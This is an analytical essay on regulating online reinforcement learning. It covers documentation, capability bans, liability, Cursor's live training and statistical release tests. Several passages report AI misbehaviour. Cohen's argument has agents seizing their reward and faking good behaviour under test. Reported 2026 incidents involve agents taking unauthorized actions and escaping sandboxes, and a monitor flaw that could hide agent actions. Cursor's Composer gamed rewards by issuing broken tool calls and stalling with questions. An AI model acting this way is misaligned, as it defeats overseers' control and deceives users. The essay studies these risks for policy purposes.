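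This works only if someone measures the right thing. In the example, nobody was counting diesel vehicles until Caltrans noticed the problem. Reviews must also keep up with the system's updates. At one update every two hours, the code editor Cursor would go through about 500 versions between meetings six weeks apart. Automatic triggers could help, for instance by suspending learning when a safety measure crosses a set limit. But revising a system after the fact is suitable only when its harms build up slowly and can be put right.

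### Who may refuse a deployment

A Reward Report does not by itself give anyone the power to stop a system. In the freeway example, Oakland and Berkeley can review and contest how the controller performs, but Caltrans operates it. The template suggests that a named group might have the right to demand an audit, which is weaker than a veto.

The white paper's long-term goal is for public authorities to certify RL systems for particular domains and for designers to hold credentials, much as civil engineers do. An authority could then refuse a deployment by withholding a certificate. However, Gilbert and colleagues do not specify what would have to be proven about a system, or how much uncertainty is too much.

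Mandatory certification makes the two proposals similar, because a system that needs approval is banned until it is approved. They still differ when a designer reports that nobody knows how the domain will respond. Lambert's rule would probably keep the system offline, while a duty to document would let it run with the uncertainty documented. A regulator could combine them by requiring approval where a mistake might be irreversible and accepting a public report elsewhere.

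There is little sign that companies or agencies have adopted the format. In January 2026 the project's website, Reward Reports, named no outside organisation that used the format. In *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, a page of a Hugging Face online course, Lambert wrote that the corporations behind some of the most influential systems are largely unregulated, so "the burden of documentation falls on the public". Canada requires a risk assessment when its government buys automated systems, and the European Commission's draft AI law included documentation duties, but Gilbert and colleagues object that such frameworks often assume that systems do not change. Their most complete changelog for a real system is for MovieLens, a film recommender run by university researchers who had already published its history and had little commercial reason to keep it secret.

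## The case for restricting by the capability of the learning agent

A regulator could rate a domain on Lambert's three axes, or read a complete Reward Report, and still not know how capable the learning system is. Some researchers think capability matters most because a strong enough agent could escape human control from almost any setting. They think the law should therefore limit which agents developers may build as well as where they may use them.

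*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, April 2024) is the main statement of this view. It argues that governments need rules for AI systems that nobody can test safely. Michael Cohen, the lead author and a researcher at Berkeley, explained the reasoning at more length that October in a Center for AI Policy interview, *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*.

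### Which agents the proposal covers

Cohen and his co-authors are concerned with long-term planning agents, which they define as algorithms designed to make plans and to favour whichever plan the algorithm expects to best serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen's central example is RL agents with long horizons. He accepts that some of these planning agents would be harmless or even wonderful, but says nobody knows how to build those reliably.

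The definition does not specify how long a "long" horizon is. A law would have to state the horizon in units of time rather than as a number of decisions, because 100 decisions take ten seconds for a program that trades ten times a second and more than three months for one that acts once a day.

Cohen has designed an agent that would fall outside the definition. It works in a sealed room with one person and maximises reward only until the end of the current episode. To open the door, the person must press a button that first ends the episode. Nothing the agent does to the outside world can therefore affect the reward it is maximising, so it has no reason to plan for such effects. Cohen concedes that a sealed agent cannot interact with the economy at high speed, which many companies would want.

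Cohen would also exempt systems that only imitate people. An imitator may need superhuman calculation to predict what a person would write, but its output is about as effective as the person's own work. Language models are harder to classify because they first learn to imitate human text and then usually go through some RL. In 2024 he called them technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones". That limited strength is less of a reason to exempt them in 2026, when developers of the leading models plan very large RL runs.

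### Why safety tests might fail

The argument for a ban depends on a dilemma about testing. Set out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. An agent that maximises reward over a long horizon gains by controlling the source of its reward and by stopping people from interfering.
2. A sufficiently capable agent can find a plan that achieves this.
3. To learn from its behaviour whether it would carry out such a plan, testers must either give it a real opportunity or make it believe that it has one.
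4. If the opportunity is real, the agent may succeed, so the test is unsafe.
5. If the opportunity is fake, the agent may recognise the test and behave well until its release, so a pass is uninformative.
6. Therefore, no test of such an agent's behaviour is both safe and informative.

The claim that an agent gains by controlling its reward comes from an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. Suppose a company rewards an agent according to customers' ratings, which arrive as a number on a computer. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward comes from pleasing customers and the hypothesis that it comes from the number. The agent can test which is right by changing the number. If it forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, hasn't ruled out the second one in advance, and can run the experiment without giving up much, it has reason to try. Once it learns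 that the number determines its reward, it can set the number to the maximum. After that, only an interruption could reduce its reward. Because the chance of interruption never falls to zero, the agent always gains a little by acquiring more resources to defend itself.

This is the most disputable step. People also learn from rewards, yet many would refuse a machine that gave them pleasant experiences for life. Cohen acknowledges this difference and says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain it. He expects capable RL agents to differ from people because RL algorithms are meant to make agents choose whatever maximises reward. But training only guarantees that behaviour which scored well becomes more common. An agent might learn to please customers without ever treating reward as a goal. The argument shows what a perfect maximiser would do, but how closely real systems resemble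 one is an empirical question.

The dilemma about testing is also a matter of degree, because a pass is weaker evidence of safety the more likely a dangerous agent is to recognise the test. Suppose testers believe there is a 10% chance that an agent would seize control if it could. A harmless agent always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test. If a dangerous agent would recognise it 5% of the time, a pass lowers the estimated chance of danger from 10% to about 0.6%. If it would recognise it 95% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9.5%. More tests would help a great deal if the agent's chance of recognising each one did not depend on whether it had recognised the others. With a 50% chance each time, ten passes would lower the estimate to about 0.01%. However, an agent that recognises one simulation can probably recognise the next.

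Cohen expects tests that deceive agents to work for years and then fail once agents can detect them, so even hundreds of successful studies on weaker agents could not be used to predict how more capable ones would behave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly concluded in a December 2024 report that evaluations can show a minimum level of capability but cannot ensure safety on their own.

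Testers could avoid the dilemma by examining an agent's internal activity instead of its behaviour. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that OpenAI already runs on the internal activity of its models during training. If such methods could reliably reveal an agent's plans, it would not matter whether the agent recognised a test. OpenAI uses the detectors to flag activity for further investigation, which is much easier than proving that an agent is safe.

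### What the law would forbid

Cohen and his co-authors conclude that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents. Their institute, CHAI, quotes this conclusion in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024). They also propose controlling the resources needed to build such agents and, according to their article's abstract, making reporting mandatory. Lambert would let researchers study a dangerous application in simulation, but Cohen and his co-authors would prohibit building a sufficiently capable agent at all, because it might escape while still in training.

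To set the threshold, Cohen would first list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control and take over infrastructure. Experts would then estimate how much computing power and what type of training those abilities require. Developers could freely build anything below that level, and the law would relax as scientists found ways to verify that stronger agents were safe. He gave no firm figure. He suggested a limit of 10 to the "20 something" arithmetic operations, or perhaps "30 something", depending on the next few years of progress, and those two guesses could differ by a factor of more than a billion.

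The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, adopted the idea in its recommendations for an AI summit in South Korea. It wanted governments to prohibit long-term planning agents until developers could make them understandable and fully controllable. Separately, it proposed treating any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations as high-risk.

Training compute is easier to check than capability but measures it poorly. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler call it an "imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend using it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. They point out that better algorithms keep reducing the compute required for a given ability. If that compute fell tenfold, an agent that once needed 10²⁶ operations to train would need only 10²⁵, and a law with a threshold between the two would no longer cover it.

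*The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI developer Cohere, argues that companies could game a compute limit instead of addressing the risks. Cohere has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but experts without one also disagree about compute. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, 2025) asked experts about 98 statements and found them divided on what role compute should play.

*AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) supports the concern about planning agents but notes that a limit on training misses abilities that an agent gains afterward, when it runs. It proposes instead limiting the sequences of actions that an agent may carry out on its own. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (July 2026) gives a reason not to rely on such permissions alone. An office worker with full administrator access may do only routine tasks, but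 the employer cannot guarantee that the worker will continue to do so. The paper therefore classifies agents by what their design makes possible, regardless of what they are allowed to do or have done so far.

Lawmakers have also tried to target harm directly. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 dealt with AI that could cause mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage. Cohen thought it sensible but said it was not really about losing control of AI. The bill based its duties on how much harm a model could do, so it would have imposed the same duties for an imitator and a long-term planner with the same dangerous abilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

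### What a ban would cost

Cohen admits that his rule would stop some harmless agents. He thinks researchers can narrow the rule over time but that society cannot wait for them to finish. The strength of this argument depends on what the forbidden agents would have done. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. It proposes that experts specify the kinds of automated AI research likely to bring severe risks and set thresholds for them. Only companies that cross a threshold would face incentives to shift their resources.

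Bengio and others answer the worry about lost benefits differently. They argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system trained to explain events and estimate probabilities could design scientific experiments without RL agents. They call it a Scientist AI and think it would be safer because it would have no goals to pursue in the world. A commenter on the same LessWrong post doubted this, since a powerful system that forms hypotheses about everything is likely to form some about itself, and errors in its picture of the world could act like persistent goals. Even if the commenter is wrong, a Scientist AI would not replace RL for tasks that require action, such as driving a car or balancing a grid.

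A ban also makes it harder to meet the condition for lifting it. Developers would be allowed to build strong agents once they know how to make them safe, but they cannot experiment on strong agents to find out. Lambert's proposal has a similar problem, which simulation and logged data partly solve. The problem is worse for Cohen's proposal because he argues that results from weaker agents may not carry over to stronger ones. He is relying on theory instead, and he told the Center for AI Policy that the field does not "really have a roadmap even".

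Some academics commonly reply that they don't deal in speculation, and others that they worry more about a different risk. He considers both replies evasions because neither identifies a false premise. That complaint is fair, but someone who doubts that real agents will resemble perfect maximisers is disputing a premise, and a ban this broad is justified only if that premise is at least fairly likely.

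### Where the domain test and the capability test disagree

A small trading program that adjusts its prices after every sale and treats each decision as a one-off fails Lambert's test, because it works in an open market whose dynamics nobody can model well. Lambert would probably keep it offline. The program passes the capability test because it does not plan ahead and needs little computing power. Yet many simple programs can together cause a crash that none of them could cause alone, and a regulator that looked only at each agent's capability would miss this risk.

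A leading language model might learn to write software inside an isolated computer system. Its environment is a program, so engineers know the dynamics exactly, and in theory every effect stays inside the system. Lambert's ban would not apply, because the model isn't learning in a real-world setting. The model could still fail the capability test if its training taught it to plan over long periods.

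This second case became a practical concern in 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic affected outside computer systems during training or testing. An isolated environment that contains a weak agent may not contain a strong one, so whether an environment is closed depends on the agent as well as the domain. Lambert's criteria could account for this if a regulator rated each pairing of agent and environment, including training environments that developers describe as closed.

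### The training pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited a July incident that affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. Shepparton News reported that the company did not answer questions about when the pause began.

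OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after its two-week training pause because it wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, since they were exempt from the hold according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Many other tasks involving Astra had to wait until they met a stricter security standard.

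Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in August that its safeguards made this kind of pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Around the start of September, it disclosed that it had suspended the riskier RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported. It used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated environments. Most RL had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some high-risk environments remained closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring.

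OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, after another training incident five days earlier. It stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and using them internally with tools, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. On 28 September, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

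OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement. By then, it had barred internet access during training, used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its isolated environments, and fixed the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company planned to abandon the training run where the September incident occurred and start a new one. Reuters did not report whether the largest run, on hold since August, had begun.

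These cases partly support the argument about testing. Some incidents happened during evaluations of dangerous abilities, so a safety test can itself do harm outside the laboratory. The cases give less support to the claim that agents would hide their intentions from testers. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety group that examined the July incident for OpenAI, described agents seeking a higher score rather than following a long-term scheme. Anthropic found that one of its models kept believing it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was not. A model that misbehaves when it thinks nothing is real is easier to catch in a test than one that behaves well because it suspects a test.

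The finding about score-seeking also casts doubt on Cohen's emphasis on long horizons. An agent that seeks only a high score on its current task can do serious damage before the task ends, and a law limited to long-term planners might not cover it.

OpenAI's new rules set requirements by capability. Models at or above the level of a model called Sol need monitoring whenever they use tools in RL training or evaluation, and Astra needs it whenever it uses tools at all. If staff cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In the September incident, an alert went off within 15 minutes. But during an earlier pilot review, Redwood and the evaluator METR had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. Reuters reported that OpenAI had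 patched the flaw and that the two groups had not verified the fix.

The conditions for restarting were much weaker than Cohen's. OpenAI resumed after improving its containment and monitoring, whereas Cohen would require proof that a sufficiently capable agent would not escape even if it could. Each company also chose when to stop and restart. In February 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument against one developer pausing alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

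## The case for permission with safeguards

Opponents of special restrictions would let companies use RL that learns from the public unless someone can show that serious harm is likely. They would limit the damage with safeguards and leave the rest to ordinary law. Like OpenAI with its own training, they would not demand proof that it is harmless.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute in Washington, calls the general idea permissionless innovation. His book *Permissionless Innovation*, from the Mercatus Center, starts by asking whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy something new. He answers in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (2017) that people should usually be free to try out new inventions and new ways of doing business without asking first, unless someone has a compelling case that an invention will seriously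 harm society. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* lists this view under "Let the Market Handle It", which is slightly unfair because the exception leaves governments some power to intervene.

The default matters most when a system gets an extreme rating on Lambert's modelling criterion. If nobody can predict how a system will affect its surroundings, nobody can make a compelling case that it will do serious harm or show that it won't. Lambert would then keep the system offline, while Thierer would let it run.

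Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin apply similar reasoning to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank. They hold that most innovations are beneficial and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and step in only where markets, courts and existing rules will not be enough. They accept precaution for nuclear power, because a mistake there could be catastrophic. They also object that a system that changes frequently might need repeated approval, a practical problem that applies directly to online RL.

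### How Cursor trains on its users

The code editor Cursor is a useful test of these claims because its engineers have described their method in some detail. They first used live training on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

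0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks that involve editing files and running commands. In March 2026, Cursor described live training for Composer, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, and turns the users' responses into rewards. Cursor then adjusts the model, tests the new version on a set of tasks, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about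 five hours, so a regulator that had to approve every version could receive nearly five applications a day.

Jackson and colleagues want live data because real users are hard to simulate accurately. They say simulated coding environments have worked very well, and that coding is much easier to simulate than robotics. A copy of a computer can run the model's commands just as the original would, but a simulated programmer is only a guess at how a real one would respond. Live training removes that source of error.

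Training in a real environment also avoids the problem of models detecting a simulator. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said on the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes work out that its environment is fake and then try tricks there to get a better reward.

Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. After live training of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error and do not say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points.

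The company has a commercial interest in the method because its users supply training data as they work, and having its own model lets it compete on price with larger developers. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from DeepLearning.AI, gives an average cost of $0.44 per task for a fast version of Composer 2.5, compared with $4.14 for a rival product running Claude Opus 4.7.

### Which kinds of cheating users would notice

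Cursor's engineers found two reward hacks. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained a broken call. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

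The second hack was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Because it could not lose reward for code it had not written, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. These questions help when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how many Composer asked. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

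Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, because a model can exploit every step in how data is collected and scored. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to finish their work, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

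This argument is convincing for faults that disrupt the user's work. A programmer soon notices a broken command or repeated pointless questions. But Cursor caught the excess questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and Jackson and colleagues do not say that user complaints exposed either hack. Cursor's scoring of users' reactions had failed to discourage the behaviour.

Other hacks would please users. Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix a program that fails a test. Composer could repair the fault or weaken the test until the program passes. A programmer who doesn't read the code would keep either edit without complaint. The same goes for an edit that hides error messages, or one that works well but lets an attacker read customers' data. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months, and the customers it harms don't affect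 the reward. Assistants that learn to flatter people present a similar problem outside programming.

Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model. That is correct, but reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want.

### What a ban on live learning would forfeit

Critics of precaution often cite very large losses. ITIF estimated that if the United States banned self-driving cars, it would lose potential savings of $900 billion a year from fewer crashes. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) opposes a bill that would pause advanced AI development, and cites a projected $10.3 trillion of AI investment between 2025 and 2032. Investment is a cost, however, so the second figure reflects how much companies are prepared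 to spend, not how much the public would lose.

Lambert's proposal would still let a company release a system trained offline, so the loss from a ban is the difference between the system with live learning and the best version without it. Neither figure measures that loss. For Composer, the A/B results suggest a difference of a few percent on the two measures of quality, though it could grow as improvements accumulate.

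The difference could be much larger where simulators are poor and logged data is scarce, as with home robots, and in some domains it could include lives. ITIF argues that AI should not have to meet a higher standard than people do, so self-driving cars should be legal once they are safer than human drivers. Suppose drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, and a fleet that learns on the road would kill 70, including 10 through exploration. A regulator that looked only at those 10 deaths would forbid the fleet and lose the chance to save 30 people a year. But if the same fleet with a frozen policy would kill 65, the regulator should insist on the frozen policy, because live learning should have to improve on the same cars without it, not just on human drivers.

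### Relying on liability

Opponents of new restrictions also point out that the law already punishes many of these harms. Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, advised Congress to focus on what algorithms do rather than what goes into them. He lists existing remedies, including product recalls, civil rights law, laws against deceptive practices, and lawsuits under common law. His testimony that September, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" model with an American "try-first" one. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) similarly holds that companies cannot escape a claim by arguing that "the AI did it". ITIF would hold the operator who deploys a system responsible, with penalties that rise with the operator's negligence and the severity of the harm.

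Liability has an advantage where dynamics are hard to model, because it does not require a regulator to predict anything. The operator pays if harm occurs, so it has a reason to look for problems first. But this works only if victims know they were harmed, can trace the harm to the operator, and can accept money as a remedy. Online RL makes tracing harder, because a court could need old copies of the system and its logs to establish which of several hundred versions caused the harm. If a news feed makes a million people slightly more anxious, probably none of them has a claim worth bringing.

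Some people on the same side of the debate have little faith in the courts. A study on the R Street Institute's list of external publications calls litigation "anything but efficient" and warns of disputes based on vague laws and open-ended theories of harm. If that is right, lawsuits are a poor substitute for clear rules set in advance.

Several of these writers want some new rules. Thierer told Congress that transparency requirements or tailored liability rules might be needed. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models. Thierer and Neil Chilson criticised the decision in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* and asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety". In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) argues that light-touch regulation can address the core concerns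 without sacrificing innovation. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends expiry dates and compulsory reviews for AI rules.

In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) believes that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of the most advanced models. This view is closer to Lambert's focus on domains than to Cohen's focus on capability.

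### Limits, staged release and rollback

An operator can also reduce harm directly, for example by limiting what the system may do. A drug-dosing system might be allowed to try doses between 80% and 120% of a hospital's guideline dose, while separate software blocks any dose outside that range. The limit works even if the system learns badly, provided its designers know which actions are dangerous. But it may not prevent harm from a series of permitted actions, such as a slightly high dose every day for a month.

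Staged release limits how many people a bad policy can reach. The faulty policy in the earlier video app example caused 100 extra harms a day, but on 1% of the traffic it would cause only one a day. But the operator would take longer to notice the fault. In a week, that 1% would produce about 21 harms instead of the usual 14, and even without the fault, chance would produce 21 or more in about one week in 20. A company that updates its policy every few hours would have to update less often to get even this weak evidence.

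Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the policy when something goes wrong. For software this can take minutes, if the operator has kept the old version and has an alarm that detects the problem. But restoring the policy cannot undo a fatal overdose or a change in what creators make.

### Proof that a new policy is better

A stricter safeguard keeps the current policy in place until tests show that a new one beats it. Because a good result may be luck, the operator needs a lower bound on the new policy's true average score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, supplies one. If n independent trials each give a score from 0 to 1, the 95% lower bound is

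observed average − √(ln 20 / 2n)

where 20 is 1 divided by the accepted 5% chance of error.

Suppose the current policy has a known average of 0.90, and the new one averages 0.93 in tests. After 1,000 trials, the margin is √(2.996/2,000), or about 0.039. The lower bound is therefore about 0.891, which is below 0.90, so the new policy fails. After 5,000 trials, the margin shrinks to 0.017, the lower bound rises to 0.913, and the policy passes. The policy needs at least 1,665 trials to pass with this improvement, and would need about 15,000 if the observed improvement were only 0.01.

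Cursor's rule is weaker because it requires only that a new version show no significant regressions. If "significant" means statistically significant, a version that averaged 0.87 over 1,000 trials could pass, because with the same margin of 0.039 its true average might be as high as 0.909.

Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck. One release every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. If none were better than the 0.90 baseline, a test with a 5% error rate could still pass up to 88 of them on average. To keep the yearly chance of any such mistake below 5%, the operator could divide the 5% equally among the tests. A version with an observed improvement of 0.03 would then need about 5,800 trials instead of 1,665, which a popular product can easily supply.

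Getting the trials is the harder problem. Simulated trials reintroduce the simulator's errors, and live trials are experiments on people. Logged data avoid both problems but may need weights of up to 1,000, as in the earlier example of a clip the old app rarely showed. The scores then range from 0 to 1,000, which makes Hoeffding's margin 1,000 times wider.

Rare but serious harms need a separate test, because good average performance can hide them. If a policy does no harm in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harm is about 3/n. A policy with that rate would complete n trials without harm only about 5% of the time.

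Cursor Tab, for example, handles 400 million requests a day. If Cursor sent 1% of them to a new version, it would have about 333,000 trials after two hours. Even if none caused harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 9 in a million, or 3,600 harms a day at full scale. After 18 hours without harm, that upper bound would fall to 1 in a million, or 400 harms a day. By then, at its usual pace, Cursor would have updated Tab at least nine more times.

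### Effects that the tests miss

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that someone records each harm. A thousand suggestions to one programmer provide much less evidence than a thousand suggestions to different people, because the programmer's project and habits affect all of them. The average can also hide poor results for one group. A policy that scores 0.70 for 5% of users and 0.942 for everyone else averages 0.93.

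A short trial misses slow effects. A version of Composer that writes hard-to-maintain code may look better for a week but create months of work for its users later. Cursor could check for this by keeping a small group of users on an old version for half a year and comparing the number of faults in their software with the number in software from users on the new version.

That comparison doesn't work for effects on third parties. If a video app's new policy encourages creators to make angrier videos, people on the old policy see those videos too, so the difference between the two groups understates the harm. The operator would have to try the policies in separate places, such as countries that share few creators, and survey people who do not use the app.

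Conditions can also change after a policy has passed testing. A trading agent's good results in a calm month are little evidence of how it will behave in a panic. If thousands of traders adopt the agent, their trades will also change the market. Monthly retesting might catch a gradual decline in performance, but it would be too slow for a crash that develops within minutes.

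## Can the dynamics be modelled well enough?

Under Lambert's first criterion, how well engineers can model the dynamics, online RL is acceptable mainly where it is least useful. Engineers who have an accurate model can train a policy in simulation, freeze it and install it, so they have little need for online RL. If they lack such a model, they may have to train the policy on the real system, where they can least predict what the learning will do.

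In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester wrote that real systems rarely have good simulators and that some, such as data-centre cooling plants, are too complex to model properly. Without a simulator, they wrote, "all acting and exploring must be done on the real system".

The criterion can still encourage developers who have a good simulator to use it before they experiment on anyone. A model that is too crude to train a policy may also be good enough to identify dangerous actions. An engineer who cannot forecast a building's energy use may know exactly how cold the water in a chiller can get before it freezes. Lambert's argument on Interconnects relied on such knowledge, because he valued Maxwell's equations for showing which actions would cut the power. This raises the question of whether the criterion should measure how well engineers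 can predict a system or how well they can limit the damage it does.

### How small errors add up

A result called the simulation lemma limits how much a model's errors can matter. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it and improve on it. Suppose the same policy runs in reality and in a model. Its value V is the discounted sum of rewards it can expect in reality, and V̂ is the sum it can expect in the model. If the model has the rewards right and errs only about what happens next, then

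|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the model's largest error in a single step. The error is measured as total variation, which is the biggest gap between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of next states. For example, if the model gives a power line a 3.0% chance of tripping in the next five minutes and the true chance is 3.1%, ε is at least 0.001.

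The formula divides by 1 − γ twice because the model can err at any of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each error can affect about as many later steps. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. An ε of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9, so the model's estimate is off by at most about a tenth of the maximum. An ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 99, which is almost useless to an engineer because the value must lie between 0 and 100 anyway.

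Lobel and Parr show that the classic bound is too pessimistic when errors are large. It assumes that the model can misplace another share ε of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. Their exact bound, again with correct rewards, is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

The bound is 9.0 for an ε of 0.001 and 49.7 for an ε of 0.01. No tighter bound is possible, because some systems reach this one. For example, a machine might earn 1 at every step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. If the simulator leaves out a 1% chance of breaking at each step, the policy scores 100 in simulation and about 50 in reality.

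Training a policy in the model can double the loss, because the model may overestimate the value of the selected policy and underestimate the value of the best one. With an ε of 0.001, the selected policy could fall up to 18 points short of the best available.

The further ahead an agent plans, the more accurate its model also needs to be. To keep the error below a tenth of the maximum value, ε must be no more than about 0.0011 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but can be up to 0.012 when γ is 0.9. A single accuracy standard for a whole domain would not account for this elevenfold difference.

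It would be hard to turn the lemma into a legal test. The error ε has to hold for every situation and action, including those that nobody has tried. Even in one situation, estimating a 3% chance to within 0.001 takes about 112,000 independent observations. The lemma also concerns average reward, so a policy that loses 1% of its reward in every run has the same value as one that loses all of it in one run out of a hundred. A regulator would care a great deal about that difference if the policy were running a hospital ward.

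### Why a good average can mislead

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that developers should not judge a model by its average error on recorded data, as they usually do. An RL algorithm searches for whatever scores well, so it tends to find the few places where the simulator predicts better results than the real system would give. A model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that the policy learns to visit repeatedly.

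One proposed method is to train the simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy whose real and simulated values differ most. The simulator then adjusts to shrink that difference. In control experiments, this cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for decisions, and policies trained purely in simulation came close to the best real performance.

High accuracy may also be unnecessary. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly, but it still gives the correct value for every policy if the static doesn't affect the task. However, the opponent needs data from the real system to expose the simulator's errors, so the method reduces live experiments but doesn't always eliminate them.

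### Plasma control, learned in simulation

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold the very hot gas, or plasma, needed for nuclear fusion. Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a policy to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). They did all the training in a physics simulator, then ran the policy on the machine without training it further.

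The policy sent commands 10,000 times a second. The team wanted to keep the plasma's current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and its shape within 2 centimetres. In the main test, the typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. The policy also held two plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

The training mattered as well as the physics. The team varied the plasma's pressure and resistivity during training, and added delays and sensor noise, so that the policy would not depend on one exact version of the machine. They also knew where the simulator was unreliable, and used rewards and stopping rules to teach the policy to avoid those regions and respect operating limits such as the maximum coil current. A follow-up paper, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), used the same approach and improved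 the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation. New experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

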